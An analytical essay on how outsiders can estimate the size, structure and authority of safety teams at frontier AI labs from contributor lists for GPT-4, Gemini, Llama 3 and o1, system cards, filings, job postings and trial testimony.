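# Inferring the team structure of frontier AI labs from contributor lists and public records

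## What outsiders try to learn about a lab, and from which records

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They rarely publish organization charts, so outsiders who want to know how a lab divides up its staff have to infer it from the credits in technical reports, job advertisements, regulatory filings, news stories and court testimony. A typical question is how many people at OpenAI work on safety and who they report to.

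The closest thing outsiders have to a count of OpenAI's safety staff comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board, described the company's safety groups in his testimony. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at openai* (2026), a live-blog entry on that testimony, gives the total in its title but no breakdown by team, and it is unclear whether the total includes people who work on safety only part of the time. Outsiders know who manages the safety teams from an internal memo that Wired saw. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays Wired's story, reports that the teams have answered to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, since July 2026. By August, the list of teams was also in dispute. *OpenAI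 preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from models, and that OpenAI replied that the team remains.

The public record is thin partly because labs want to keep it that way. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) notes that AI companies guard their strategies closely, and a list of staff by team would reveal much of a lab's strategy to competitors. Employees who talk to outsiders also take a risk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, though the three dispute the company's account. That case concerned model designs, not staffing, but it probably makes employees more careful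 in all their conversations. Subpoenas may not yield much either. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas about AI incidents with a little public material and some redacted correspondence.

### Size, structure and authority

The question about OpenAI's safety staff runs together matters that need different evidence.

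Size is the number of people who do a given kind of work. A figure for size needs a date, a definition of the work and a unit. The unit matters because two people who each work half their time on safety count as two by headcount but as one full-time equivalent (FTE). The figure from the Musk trial is a claim about size.

A lab's structure means which teams exist, what each one does and who manages it. The chain of managers above a team is its reporting line. The Information, a technology news outlet, keeps a chart of OpenAI for its subscribers. The chart, last updated on November 26, 2025, shows more than 30 of the company's leaders, or roughly 1% of its more than 3,000 employees at the time.

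Authority is what a team can stop or change. In its clearest form it is a decision right, a formal power to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave an example at the Musk trial. She testified that Microsoft deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 model in India, through its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, NeuronFeed reported. Someone who knew that the board existed, and even how many people sat on it, could easily have guessed wrong about that launch. (Musk's lawyers called Campbell, according to Piedmont Exedra, so one side of the case chose her as a witness.)

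A person's position on an org chart is also a poor guide to their influence. In November 2025 The Information noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, reported to Altman and spent most of his time writing code. By July 2026 he was running the ChatGPT product business, and PYMNTS cites a CNBC report that described him as the company's new second-in-command. He may have had a lot of influence all along.

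Arguments about safety at the labs often switch between these matters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) were "being increasingly marginalized". That claim cannot be tested with a headcount, because a team can grow while managers overrule it more often, or lose half its members and keep a veto.

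### The kinds of work inside a lab

Any count of a lab's safety staff depends on how the lab divides its technical work, and those divisions match the stages of building a model fairly closely.

In pretraining, staff gather very large amounts of text, code and other data and train a model to predict what comes next in it. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Researchers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring method rates the attempts, and the training procedure makes highly rated behavior more likely. Much of this work aims to make the model more capable. Among the roles open in early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found Anthropic hiring for a team that builds reinforcement learning environments, the practice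 settings in which a model attempts its tasks, and OpenAI hiring for a team that develops training methods with self-play and simulators.

Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and how to tell when it doesn't. Some work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. OpenAI has advertised for a technical lead in safety research to find new ways to address harms from misalignment or significant mistakes, develop evaluations, and work across related teams.

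Safeguards staff build the protections around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring that catches misuse. Kolter describes OpenAI's safety systems team as handling guardrails and evaluations. Testing for dangerous capabilities is a separate job, in which staff check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could act on its own in harmful ways. OpenAI set up its preparedness team for this in 2023, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

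Some staff write rules and documents. OpenAI's model policy team develops the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. Others investigate misuse or write up results. Infobae reports that David Robinson, who resigned in October 2026, had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches. Whether he counts as safety staff depends on the definition.

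Post-training and alignment are the hardest pair to tell apart by name, because alignment researchers do much of their work through post-training. Reinforcement learning can teach a model both to write better code and to refuse help with a weapon, and one person may work on both in the same month. Kolter described OpenAI's alignment team as helping to train models in line with human values, which would ordinarily be called post-training. OpenAI's own plans also combine the terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, an outside evaluator, will review OpenAI's "post-training alignment evaluations". A credit for "post-training" therefore doesn't show whether someone worked on safety, and a person credited under "alignment" may have worked mainly on making a product follow instructions. Papers, talks and job descriptions sometimes show which work a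 person did.

For this reason it helps to keep two counts. The narrow safety count includes people whose main job is research on alignment, interpretability or dangerous capabilities. The broad safety count adds people who work on safeguards, policy for model behavior, misuse investigations and safety engineering. Of the groups that Kolter listed, alignment and preparedness belong mostly in the narrow count, while model policy and investigations belong only in the broad one. Safety systems is harder to place because its staff work on both guardrails and evaluations, some of which may test for dangerous capabilities.

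### The sources

None of the records below was made to answer questions about staffing. Who made a record, and why, is usually the best clue to what it leaves out. A model report is a developer's technical paper on a model. A system card is a document the developer publishes around a model's release, covering its risks, tests and safeguards. Either may include a contributor list, which names the people the developer credits.

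| Source | Who produces it | Purpose | How soon it dates | Questions it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports | The developer's researchers | To describe a model and credit its makers | Fixed at publication; the credits look back over the whole project | Structure; size only loosely |
| System cards | The developer's safety, research and policy staff | To document risks, tests and safeguards | Within months, as new models replace the old | Structure; sometimes authority, where the developer describes a review |
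| Job postings | Recruiters and hiring managers | To fill roles | Within weeks or months | Structure and plans for growth; not current size |
| Official filings | Executives and their lawyers | To meet legal duties, often before a sale of shares | Within a quarter or a year | Size of the whole company; authority at board level |
| Press reports and memos | Reporters; executives who write to staff | To inform readers; to announce or justify a change | Within days or months | Mostly structure; sometimes size and authority |
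| Testimony | Witnesses under oath, whom lawyers question | To support one side of a case | Often describes events years in the past | All three, where lawyers happen to ask |

Job postings are only indirect evidence of how a lab is organized. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that a single listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. Postings can also describe a procedure without showing who controls it. An OpenAI posting for a safety program manager lists tracking safety reviews and risk tables in the launch process among the duties. This is decent evidence that launches involve a safety review, but not that a bad review would stop a launch.

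Filings are more reliable on the points they cover, since a company that misleads investors can face legal penalties, but those points tend to concern the company as a whole. On October 26, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The filing includes revenue per employee, which was $6.6 million over the last 12 months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Because this figure is an average over all employees, it doesn't distinguish safety researchers from salespeople. The filing is more useful for learning who holds authority at the top of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a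 role in the company's governance. Outsiders would need other evidence to learn whether an alignment team can delay a training run.

Information about team structure goes out of date faster than anything else outsiders try to learn about a lab. In March 2026 Denain and Hutcheson counted seven open robotics roles at OpenAI and took them as a sign that the company was serious about robotics. In November, according to Ryan in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, OpenAI was breaking up its robotics team and moving the research under the chief research officer and the applied work under Brockman. OpenAI says that robotics remains part of its long-term strategy, so it was still correct in the autumn that the company worked on robots, but a chart from the spring that showed a robotics team was out of date. Similarly, Kolter said that other teams at OpenAI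 were doing some of the research of two safety teams it had dissolved, superalignment and AGI readiness.

### Who does this work, and in what order

Journalists produce much of the raw material and some of the estimates. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate of AI companies' safety staffing and suggested that all the staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Forecasters want to know where labs assign people because it helps them predict products and the pace of research; Denain and Hutcheson published their study with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Safety researchers, some of them former employees, use staffing to judge whether a lab's effort matches its public statements. Policy staff in governments and advocacy groups tend to care more about authority, because a rule that requires a safety review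 achieves little if nobody inside the lab can act on the result.

A few outsiders now see much more than this. OpenAI has agreed to give four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal material and to discussions with its researchers, ITPro reports. But the access is for assessing models and safeguards, and the evaluators may not be free to publish all they learn. After an earlier pilot, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Hindustan Times. Everyone else works from public records, and the order in which they use those records affects the result.

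An analyst should settle the question and define safety work before consulting any source. For example, "How many people work on safety at OpenAI?" might become "How many OpenAI employees had safety research as their main job on July 1, 2026?" An analyst who defines safety work after seeing the numbers will be tempted to choose the definition that gives the expected answer.

The next step is to collect the records, keeping a dated copy of every page because companies take down postings and news sites revise stories. On August 18, for example, The Next Web updated Constantin's article on the preparedness team with OpenAI's response, and the headline now presents the matter as disputed. The title field in the page's code still states as fact that OpenAI split up the team, so two people who saved different parts of the page could cite it for opposite conclusions.

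The analyst then codes the evidence by entering each item in a table with its date, its unit, its original source and the question it bears on (size, structure or authority). The original source is especially important because separate reports may share one. PYMNTS and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* both describe OpenAI's changes of July 2026, but both took the main facts from Wired, so they count as one source for those facts. Engadget adds that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, and that detail needs its own row.

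Cross-checking sources catches errors. *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?*, a page from the workforce-statistics vendor Revelio Labs, gives a headcount of 464 for December 2025. The Information's figure, from within weeks of that date, is more than 3,000. Revelio may have counted only one legal entity, or only the profiles attached to one listing. The page's average salary, $75,500, also looks far too low for a frontier lab, which is another reason not to use its headcount for the whole company.

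Analysts should express any remaining uncertainty as a range and state its date and definition. The width of the range depends on the groups they are unsure how to count. For example, an analyst who cannot work out how OpenAI's safety systems team splits its time should exclude the team from the low figure, include it in the high one, and name it as the reason for the gap.

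## Reading the contributor lists in model reports: GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3

Contributor lists name more people than any other public record of who works at a lab. The three best-known lists are organized differently. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) groups people by the work they did, Google's *Gemini* (2023) ranks them by how responsible and involved they were, and Meta's Llama 3 report (2024) sorts them by how long they had worked on the project. Only the GPT-4 list is grouped by function throughout, so it is the only one where a reader can look up who worked on model safety, though the answer changes a lot depending on which part of the list the reader uses.

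For comparison, OpenAI published separate credits for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images, and Meta used an older layout for its Llama 2 contributor list.

| Model | Grouping | Stated inclusion rule | Order of names | Role titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | By function | None | Alphabetical | All core contributors |
| GPT-4V | By function | None | Alphabetical | Leads only |
| Gemini 1.0 | By rank | A short definition of each rank | Random within a rank | Leads only |
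| Llama 2 | Two leadership tiers, then core contributors and contributors | None | Alphabetical by last name | None |
| Llama 3 | Core contributors and contributors | Two-thirds or one-fifth of the project's runtime | Alphabetical by first name | None |

### GPT-4: names grouped by function

OpenAI sorted the people behind GPT-4 into six main groups: pretraining, long context, vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation and analysis, and deployment. Each group first lists its core contributors, with a short role title describing what each person did, such as "Throughput lead". It then lists names by task under narrower credit headings, such as "Hardware correctness" and "Training run babysitting", without role titles. A seventh group, "Additional contributions", covers communications, legal work, security and other support. It also includes six senior people, among them Sam Altman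 and Ilya Sutskever, with no description of their work.

OpenAI sorted every list alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't indicate seniority. John Schulman, the overall lead for reinforcement learning and alignment, is listed fourteenth in his group.

OpenAI doesn't state its criteria for listing someone as a GPT-4 contributor. It credits four people under "Legal", then thanks every team member it has not mentioned, including people in legal, and adds that everyone at the company contributed to GPT-4. The list evidently includes some legal staff and omits others, and an outsider can't tell why. It may also include people from outside OpenAI. The name Sam Manning appears under "Economic impact evaluation" and again among the expert testers whom OpenAI thanks separately from its own staff. If both entries refer to the same person, that contributor was probably not an employee.

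### Four of 23

"Reinforcement Learning & Alignment" is the obvious group to search for OpenAI's alignment staff. The role titles of its 23 core contributors fall into the following categories.

| Work named in the role title | Core contributors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Leike, Lowe | 2 |
| Refusals and model safety | Heidecke, Chong Zhang | 2 |
| Human data, data collection and other training data | Dhar, Fedus, Gontijo-Lopes, Gross, Lee, Ouyang, Wainwright, Ward, Yoo, Zaremba | 10 |
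| Infrastructure | Brockman, Metz, Weng | 3 |
| Fine-tuning, reward model and overall training | Huizinga, Zhao, Zoph | 3 |
| Code | Tworek | 1 |
| Model creativity | Gogineni | 1 |
| Overall lead | Schulman | 1 |

Only four of the 23 have titles that name alignment or model safety. Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe were alignment co-leads, and Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang were co-leads for refusals and model safety. An analyst who counted all 23 as alignment staff because of the group's name would get a figure almost six times as high. Leike and Lowe fit the narrow safety count most clearly. Heidecke and Zhang may not belong in it, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests could fall under either research or safeguards.

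But four is much too low as a count of everyone who did safety work. The same group has a later heading, "Model safety", with 26 names. Eleven of those people are also among the 23 core contributors, including seven whose titles mention neither alignment nor safety. Teddy Lee, for example, was a product manager for human data, and Barret Zoph led training overall. OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning to train GPT-4 to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, so people who ran the training or managed the human feedback would have worked on refusals too.

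More safety work appears elsewhere in the list. "Safety and policy evaluations", which is in the evaluation group, has 24 names. Thirteen of them are also under "Model safety", so the two headings together cover 37 people. And five core contributors outside the reinforcement learning group have "safety" in a title:

- Shengli Hu, vision safety evaluations lead
- Tyna Eloundou and Kai Xiao, safety evaluations co-leads
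- Sandhini Agarwal, launch safety lead
- Dave Willner, trust and safety lead

That makes nine people with "alignment" or "safety" in a role title, and fewer than half of them are in the group with "Alignment" in its name. Searching titles for those two words would still miss some relevant people, such as Lama Ahmad, who led the expert red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and Gretchen Krueger, who was a co-lead for the system card.

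So the list supports counts of 4, 9, 26 or 37, depending on what is counted. The low figures are counts of people who led a piece of safety work, and the high ones are counts of people who did enough of it to be credited. None of them is a team size or a number of full-time equivalents. Someone who spent a week on refusals would have the same entry under "Refusals" as someone who spent a year on them.

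### The GPT-4V credits move alignment to another group

OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) looks much easier to use for counting safety staff. It divides the project into research, safety and deployment, and names leads for each. The three safety leads are Agarwal for policy research, Ahmad for red teaming and Chong Zhang for safety systems research. The safety group has 19 people, counting each person once.

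OpenAI's contributor list for GPT-4 puts alignment under research rather than in the safety group. The heading is "Deployment, alignment & post-training research", and it has 18 names. Lowe, an alignment co-lead for GPT-4, is listed there but not in the safety group. An analyst who used the safety group as a narrow count of safety staff would leave him out and include people who worked on policy.

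OpenAI published both lists in the same year, but one groups alignment with reinforcement learning and the other groups it with deployment and post-training. The lists may differ because different people compiled them, which is a simpler explanation than OpenAI having moved its alignment researchers to a different part of the company. OpenAI notes that Raul Puri assembled the GPT-4V credits, while the GPT-4 report names David Farhi under "Authorship & credit attribution".

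Leike and Heidecke don't appear in the GPT-4V credits, but their absence is not evidence that they had left, changed jobs or lost influence.

### Gemini: names ranked by involvement

Unlike OpenAI, Google defines the ranks on its list. Leads were responsible for a sub-team throughout the project, core contributors had significant impact throughout, and contributors were involved for part of it. Above these ranks are two overall technical leads (Jeffrey Dean and Oriol Vinyals), an overall lead for post-training, and program leads, who handled organization. Google states that contributions within each role are equal and that it listed the names in random order.

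The Gemini models have 34 leads, whose titles cover 16 areas: text, vision, audio, data, fine-tuning, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning techniques, human data, safety, tool use, evaluation, infrastructure, codebase, ecosystem, product and operations. Because Google defines a lead as someone responsible for a sub-team, these titles are fairly good evidence that each area had a sub-team, at least during the project. The GPT-4 titles are weaker evidence, since a "lead" there might have led one piece of work without managing anyone.

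Four leads have safety in their titles. Jilin Chen led safety for the models, and the other three (Andras Orban, Aurelien Boffy and Harish Ganapathy) are in a separate group of leads for the Gemini app. Operations has five leads among the 34 and safety has one, but this doesn't show which area had more people, because one person can lead a large sub-team.

A person's safety background may also not show in their title. Amelia Glaese's title was lead for human data, but she was also first author of a 2022 paper on improving the alignment of dialogue agents. OpenAI cites that paper as related to a method it used to train GPT-4 to refuse certain requests. She is apparently the Mia Glaese who now oversees OpenAI's safety teams. An analyst using only titles in 2023 would have had no reason to count her among the safety staff.

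Below the leads, the Gemini report lists hundreds of names without titles. Allan Dafoe and Toby Shevlane are both known for research on AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. The report cites *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities, with Shevlane as first author and Dafoe as last. Both are listed as core contributors, and nothing distinguishes them from the engineers around them. Mary Phuong, another author of that paper, is also a core contributor. Laura Weidinger, first author of a paper on the ethical and social risks of language models, has the lower rank of contributor.

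Matching names against published papers recovers some of the missing information. It works best for people who publish under their own names and tends to miss those who build internal tests or filters. The results also depend on what the analyst knows, so two careful analysts could produce different counts from the same list.

A contributor's rank is weak evidence of their power inside the company. Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, is listed as a core contributor in the same randomly ordered group as Dafoe and Shevlane, with nothing to distinguish him from the others.

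The list also includes people from outside Google DeepMind. Google names Google Research, Cloud, and the group behind the Bard chatbot and the Assistant among the other participants, but the list does not show who came from where. So even if an analyst could identify every safety person on the list, dividing their number by the total would not give the safety share of Google DeepMind's staff.

Google evidently revised the Gemini report after it renamed the product. The text describes the Gemini chatbot as "formerly known as Bard", but the list of participating groups still includes "Bard/Assistant". The app leads' titles probably changed at the same time, so it helps to record the report's version when citing them.

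### Llama 3: names sorted by time

Meta's inclusion rule for Llama 3 is the most exact of the three. Core contributors worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project's runtime, and contributors for at least one-fifth. The list is alphabetical by first name and has no teams, tasks or titles, so on its own it can't be used to work out how many people at Meta worked on safety.

The rule is ambiguous because Meta doesn't say whether it measured calendar time or working time. If a project lasted twelve months and Meta counted calendar time, someone who worked on it one day a week for nine months would qualify as a core contributor with a little under two months of work. Someone who worked on it full time for two months would have done slightly more work but would not be listed, because the minimum is a fifth of the project's length, or 2.4 months. This could particularly affect safety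 testers, who may join late and work intensively for a few weeks before release.

Meta's 2023 list for Llama 2 had more structure. It named seven people under "Science and Engineering Leadership" and six under "Technical and Management Leadership", ahead of the core contributors and contributors. The 2024 list for Llama 3 includes all 13 as core contributors, mixed in with more than 200 others. It doesn't show whether they were still leaders, or that they had been leaders before.

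The older credits also help to identify people who did safety work. Meta thanked 21 organizers of its internal red team for Llama 2, but only four of them were on the main list of contributors. Five of the 21 then became core contributors to Llama 3, and a sixth became a contributor. This may mean that Meta had come to value red teaming more, but the inclusion rule had also changed. People who organized a red team over many months might qualify under a rule based on time, regardless of how much Meta valued their work.

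One of those organizers, Aaron Grattafiori, is first on the Llama 3 list only because it is alphabetical by first name. In many scientific fields, by contrast, the first author did the most work, and people often refer to the paper by that person's name.

Papers help in reading Llama 3's contributor list, as they do with Gemini's. CyberSecEval, a benchmark Meta researchers published in 2023, tests how securely models write code. Five of the paper's first ten authors are core contributors to Llama 3, and one is a contributor. This is decent evidence that people who work on cybersecurity testing worked on Llama 3 for a large part of the project, though it doesn't show that they were testing it.

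In the body of its report, Meta disclosed two facts about how it organized the work. A separate team gathered and processed the pretraining data, with strong incentives to keep benchmark questions out of it. And only a small group of researchers who did not help develop the model could run the human evaluations or see them. These statements are better evidence of structure than anything in the list of names, and the second comes close to describing a formal restriction on developers. But Meta doesn't say which listed contributors belonged to either group.

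### What a credit heading refers to

A credit heading describes a task on one model. Readers can easily mistake it for a department, because "Model safety" and "Policy research" could also be team names.

The clearest sign that these headings differ from departments is how often the same person appears under unrelated ones. Wojciech Zaremba managed the dataset team in GPT-4's pretraining group and was the human data lead in its reinforcement learning group. Daniel Kokotajlo has credits for forecasting, adversarial testing and the system card. Puri has 14 name entries in the GPT-4V credits, spread over research, safety and deployment. An organization chart with one box per heading would put Puri in more than ten boxes, and nobody belongs to that many departments.

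A few role titles do refer to standing teams. In the GPT-4 list, four core contributors have the word "team" in their titles. Farhi managed the optimization team and Zaremba the dataset team, while Christine McLeavey was the vision team lead and Mark Chen a vision team co-lead. It is fair to conclude that OpenAI had optimization, dataset and vision teams in early 2023. It may well have had a model safety team too, but the 26 names under that heading don't establish it. None of these lists gives reporting lines. Leike and Schulman are in the same group, Leike as alignment co-lead and Schulman as overall lead. This shows that Schulman led that part of the GPT-4 project, but not that Leike reported to him.

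Because credits follow a single model, they also leave out research that didn't go into it. This affects the narrow safety count more than most other counts. For example, none of the headings or titles in the GPT-4 list mentions interpretability. People at OpenAI may have been studying it at the time but not contributed to GPT-4, or been credited for other work on the model. An alignment researcher working on methods for future models may be missing from the safety count for the same reasons. The list will include someone who filters training data for the current model, but may omit a colleague with a more central role in the lab's long-term safety research.

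Contributor lists can also make a lab's safety staff look larger than it is, because a person whose main job is training infrastructure can have an entry under "Model safety" after helping with one experiment. Since the error can go in either direction, there is no general correction. An analyst has to look up individual people, which is practical for 26 names but much less so for Google's hundreds.

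### Mistakes and judgment calls

Companies differ on whether they list executives as contributors. OpenAI credits Altman as an additional contributor. Google includes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a program lead. Meta leaves Mark Zuckerberg off the Llama 3 list and thanks him for his support instead, but it both lists and thanks Ahmad Al-Dahle, one of its AI executives. An executive's presence or absence therefore reflects custom more than how much the person did.

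The lists also contain errors. Two names appear twice in a row among the Llama 3 contributors, and the GPT-4 list includes Kokotajlo twice under the same heading. The Gemini report lists David Silver as a co-lead for fine-tuning, but no other lead for the models has that title. A name can also differ between a paper's author line and its credits. The Llama 2 paper has 68 authors, including Puxin Xu, according to the author line reproduced in Google's references. Meta's breakdown of their contributions also has 68 names, but it lists Jacob Xu instead of Puxin Xu. These are probably the same person, whom a reader merging the two lists would count twice, for a total of 69 people.

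Most of these mistakes hardly matter in a list of several hundred names, but they can matter in a count of safety staff, where the numbers are small. The GPT-4V credits list Madelaine Boyd under safety systems research, Madeline Boyd as trust and safety engineering lead, and Madeleine Boyd under trust and safety engineering. These are almost certainly the same person. If an analyst included trust and safety engineering in a broad safety count, software that compares names letter by letter would find 21 people instead of the correct 19.

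## Reading system card credits, and what to do when nobody is named

System card credits cover the testing and safeguarding of one release, so they are a better place to look for safety staff than a model report's broader contributor list. But they leave out even more of a lab's long-term safety research. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) covers o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. It describes safety evaluations, external red teaming, and the tests for dangerous capabilities that OpenAI runs under its Preparedness Framework.

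People credited on the same system card may have tested different versions of the model. OpenAI ran its own safety evaluations on the December 5 release of o1, but the outside red teamers and the preparedness evaluators used a near-final version. A credit may therefore reflect a few weeks of work on one version.

Some of the people who do this work have safety as their regular job. Others normally build models but also help with the tests, or work outside the company. Labs don't always identify who belongs to which group.

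### OpenAI's safety credits for o1

OpenAI published the credits for o1 on a separate web page, split into "Reasoning Research", for the people who built the model, and "Reasoning Technical Safety", which has seven credit headings. The table gives the number of names under each safety heading and how many of those people are also credited for reasoning research.

| Credit heading | Names | Also credited for reasoning research |
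|---|---|---|
| o1 Safety Leads | 8 | 4 |
| Safety Research | 14 | 4 |
| Safety Infrastructure | 17 | 0 |
| Preparedness Evaluations | 17 | 3 |
| External Red Teaming | 3 | 0 |
| Internal Red Teaming | 4 | 3 |
| Safety Leadership | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 70 | 17 |

The 70 name entries represent 69 or 70 people. OpenAI lists a Sam Toizer among the safety leads and a Sam Toyer under safety research, and the page doesn't show whether these are two people or one person with a misspelled name. Apart from this possible duplicate, nobody appears under two safety headings. In the GPT-4 list, the two main safety headings shared 13 people. The smaller overlap makes the o1 headings look more like real teams, but it could also mean that the compiler chose to list each person only once.

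The two largest groups are infrastructure and preparedness. None of the 17 infrastructure people has a credit for building the model, which suggests they were specialists. OpenAI doesn't explain what the infrastructure was, but it probably included the software behind filters and monitoring, since one of the 17 is Madelaine Boyd, the trust and safety engineering lead for GPT-4V. If so, most of this group belongs only in the broad safety count.

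The preparedness evaluators belong in the narrow count if testing for dangerous capabilities was their main job. Fourteen of them have no other credit on the page, and OpenAI had a preparedness team at the time, so the heading may match that team's membership fairly closely. But it wouldn't give the team's size, because any managers could be under "o1 Safety Leads" or "Safety Leadership", and anyone busy with a different model would be missing.

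"Safety Research" is harder to classify because OpenAI gives no role titles for the 14 people in this group, and the word "alignment" doesn't appear on the page. Some of them may have done alignment research, while others may have worked on refusals or on policy for model behavior. Adding them to the preparedness evaluators gives 31 people, a reasonable starting point for a narrow count of those credited on o1, but an analyst would have to look up each person before relying on that number.

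OpenAI also lists the people who led safety for this release separately from a more general "Safety Leadership" group. The seven people in that group include Johannes Heidecke, who had co-led refusals and model safety for GPT-4, and Mia Glaese, who also has two entries under reasoning research. The seven were probably managers whose responsibilities went beyond o1.

The three people listed under "External Red Teaming" were almost certainly organizers. One of them, Lama Ahmad, led expert red teaming for GPT-4, and OpenAI thanks its outside testers separately without naming them. Those testers can far outnumber the staff who manage them. OpenAI said that more than 70 external experts helped assess risks for GPT-4o, an earlier model. It has also described outsiders who review its methods and evidence, and subject experts who try a model and give their views through surveys, which it distinguishes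 from red teaming. All these outsiders contribute to safety work, but they should not be counted as OpenAI staff.

### A co-founder on the red team

OpenAI's credits page for o1 lists four people under internal red teaming: Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga, Karina Nguyen and Wojciech Zaremba. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, is also listed among the leaders of reasoning research, and he had managed the dataset team for GPT-4. Nguyen is listed as a core contributor to the reasoning research and Baker as a contributor. Huizinga has no other credit on the page, but his title on the GPT-4 list was for training work.

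Most likely, people who knew the model well spent some time trying to break it. The heading is not enough to conclude that OpenAI had a standing internal red team of four, or that Zaremba had moved to a safety job. An analyst building a table of safety staff should record that these four were credited for safety work, but that their main job was something else or is unknown.

An analyst shouldn't delete everyone who has credits on both sides of the page, because some of them probably were safety researchers. Removing all 17 would leave 53 names. It would remove Melody Guan, for example, who has credits under "Safety Research" and for reasoning research, and who later became first author of *Monitoring monitorability*, a paper about overseeing the text in which models reason. A safety researcher could also have a credit for building o1 because they trained it to reason about safety policies,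 which OpenAI reports it can do when it responds to a risky request.

### Which labs still name people

OpenAI's newer documents handle credits differently. Its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content, has only the company's name on the first page. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no contributor list at the beginning or end. It opens with a change log and a safety overview and closes with references.

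The names for o1 were on a separate page, so a card without names doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped crediting people. Anyone checking a new card should look for a similar page, and for a copy on a preprint server, because these servers ask for a list of authors even when the document has none.

Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 nor its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a person's name on its title page. Anthropic does identify some outside testers by organization. For example, its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites tests by researchers at METR. A reader can therefore learn more about Anthropic's outside testers than about the staff behind its models. By contrast, Google says that external raters red-team the Gemini app but doesn't name them, according to the AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT.

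xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has "xAI" where an academic paper would have its authors. One card can't show whether xAI's practice has changed.

Google seems to be the clearest case of decline when different kinds of document are compared. It named hundreds of people in the Gemini 1.0 technical report, while its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) open without naming anyone. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that model cards give essential information about a model, and that the company's technical reports are similar to academic papers. Academic papers have bylines, which product documentation usually lacks. The right comparison for the Gemini 1.0 report is a later technical report, such as the one for Gemini 2.5.

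The Llama 3 credits are also a poor baseline for Meta's Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model, because Meta published them in a paper about building a model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of safety documents from four labs, includes the Muse Spark report.

It is normal in late 2026 for a safety document to open with only the company's name. There is some evidence that naming contributors has become rarer at OpenAI, but no good evidence yet of a decline across the industry. To show one, an analyst would need to compare the same type of document from the same lab over several releases, including the back pages and any attached web page.

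Sometimes there is no system card. Fortune reported that OpenAI would not release a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model, and that Google planned to release a fuller safety report only once per model family. People presumably tested the models without reports too, but there was no document to credit them in.

Cards without names can still help readers infer team structure. OpenAI describes a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to the company's leaders before a launch, and a monitoring system that pages the security team about the most urgent problems. Google's report on Argon has separate chapters on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Like credit headings, these chapters describe tasks, and one team could have written several. Their length doesn't show how many people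 worked on them either. Cybersecurity gets seven pages in the misuse assessment and loss of control gets at least 30, but a large team can produce a short chapter.

### Finding the names elsewhere

When a card names nobody, its references are often the quickest way to find people. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra cites a 2026 paper on GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for attacking its own models. The reference lists only the first six authors, three of whom (Eric Wallace, Sam Toyer and Stephanie Lin) match names in the o1 safety credits. An analyst has to open the paper to see the full byline. For Google, the AI Agent Index links some Gemini 2.5 Pro tests to papers by Phuong and colleagues and Rodriguez and colleagues. Those bylines identify people who designed the tests, though other staff may have run them on the model.

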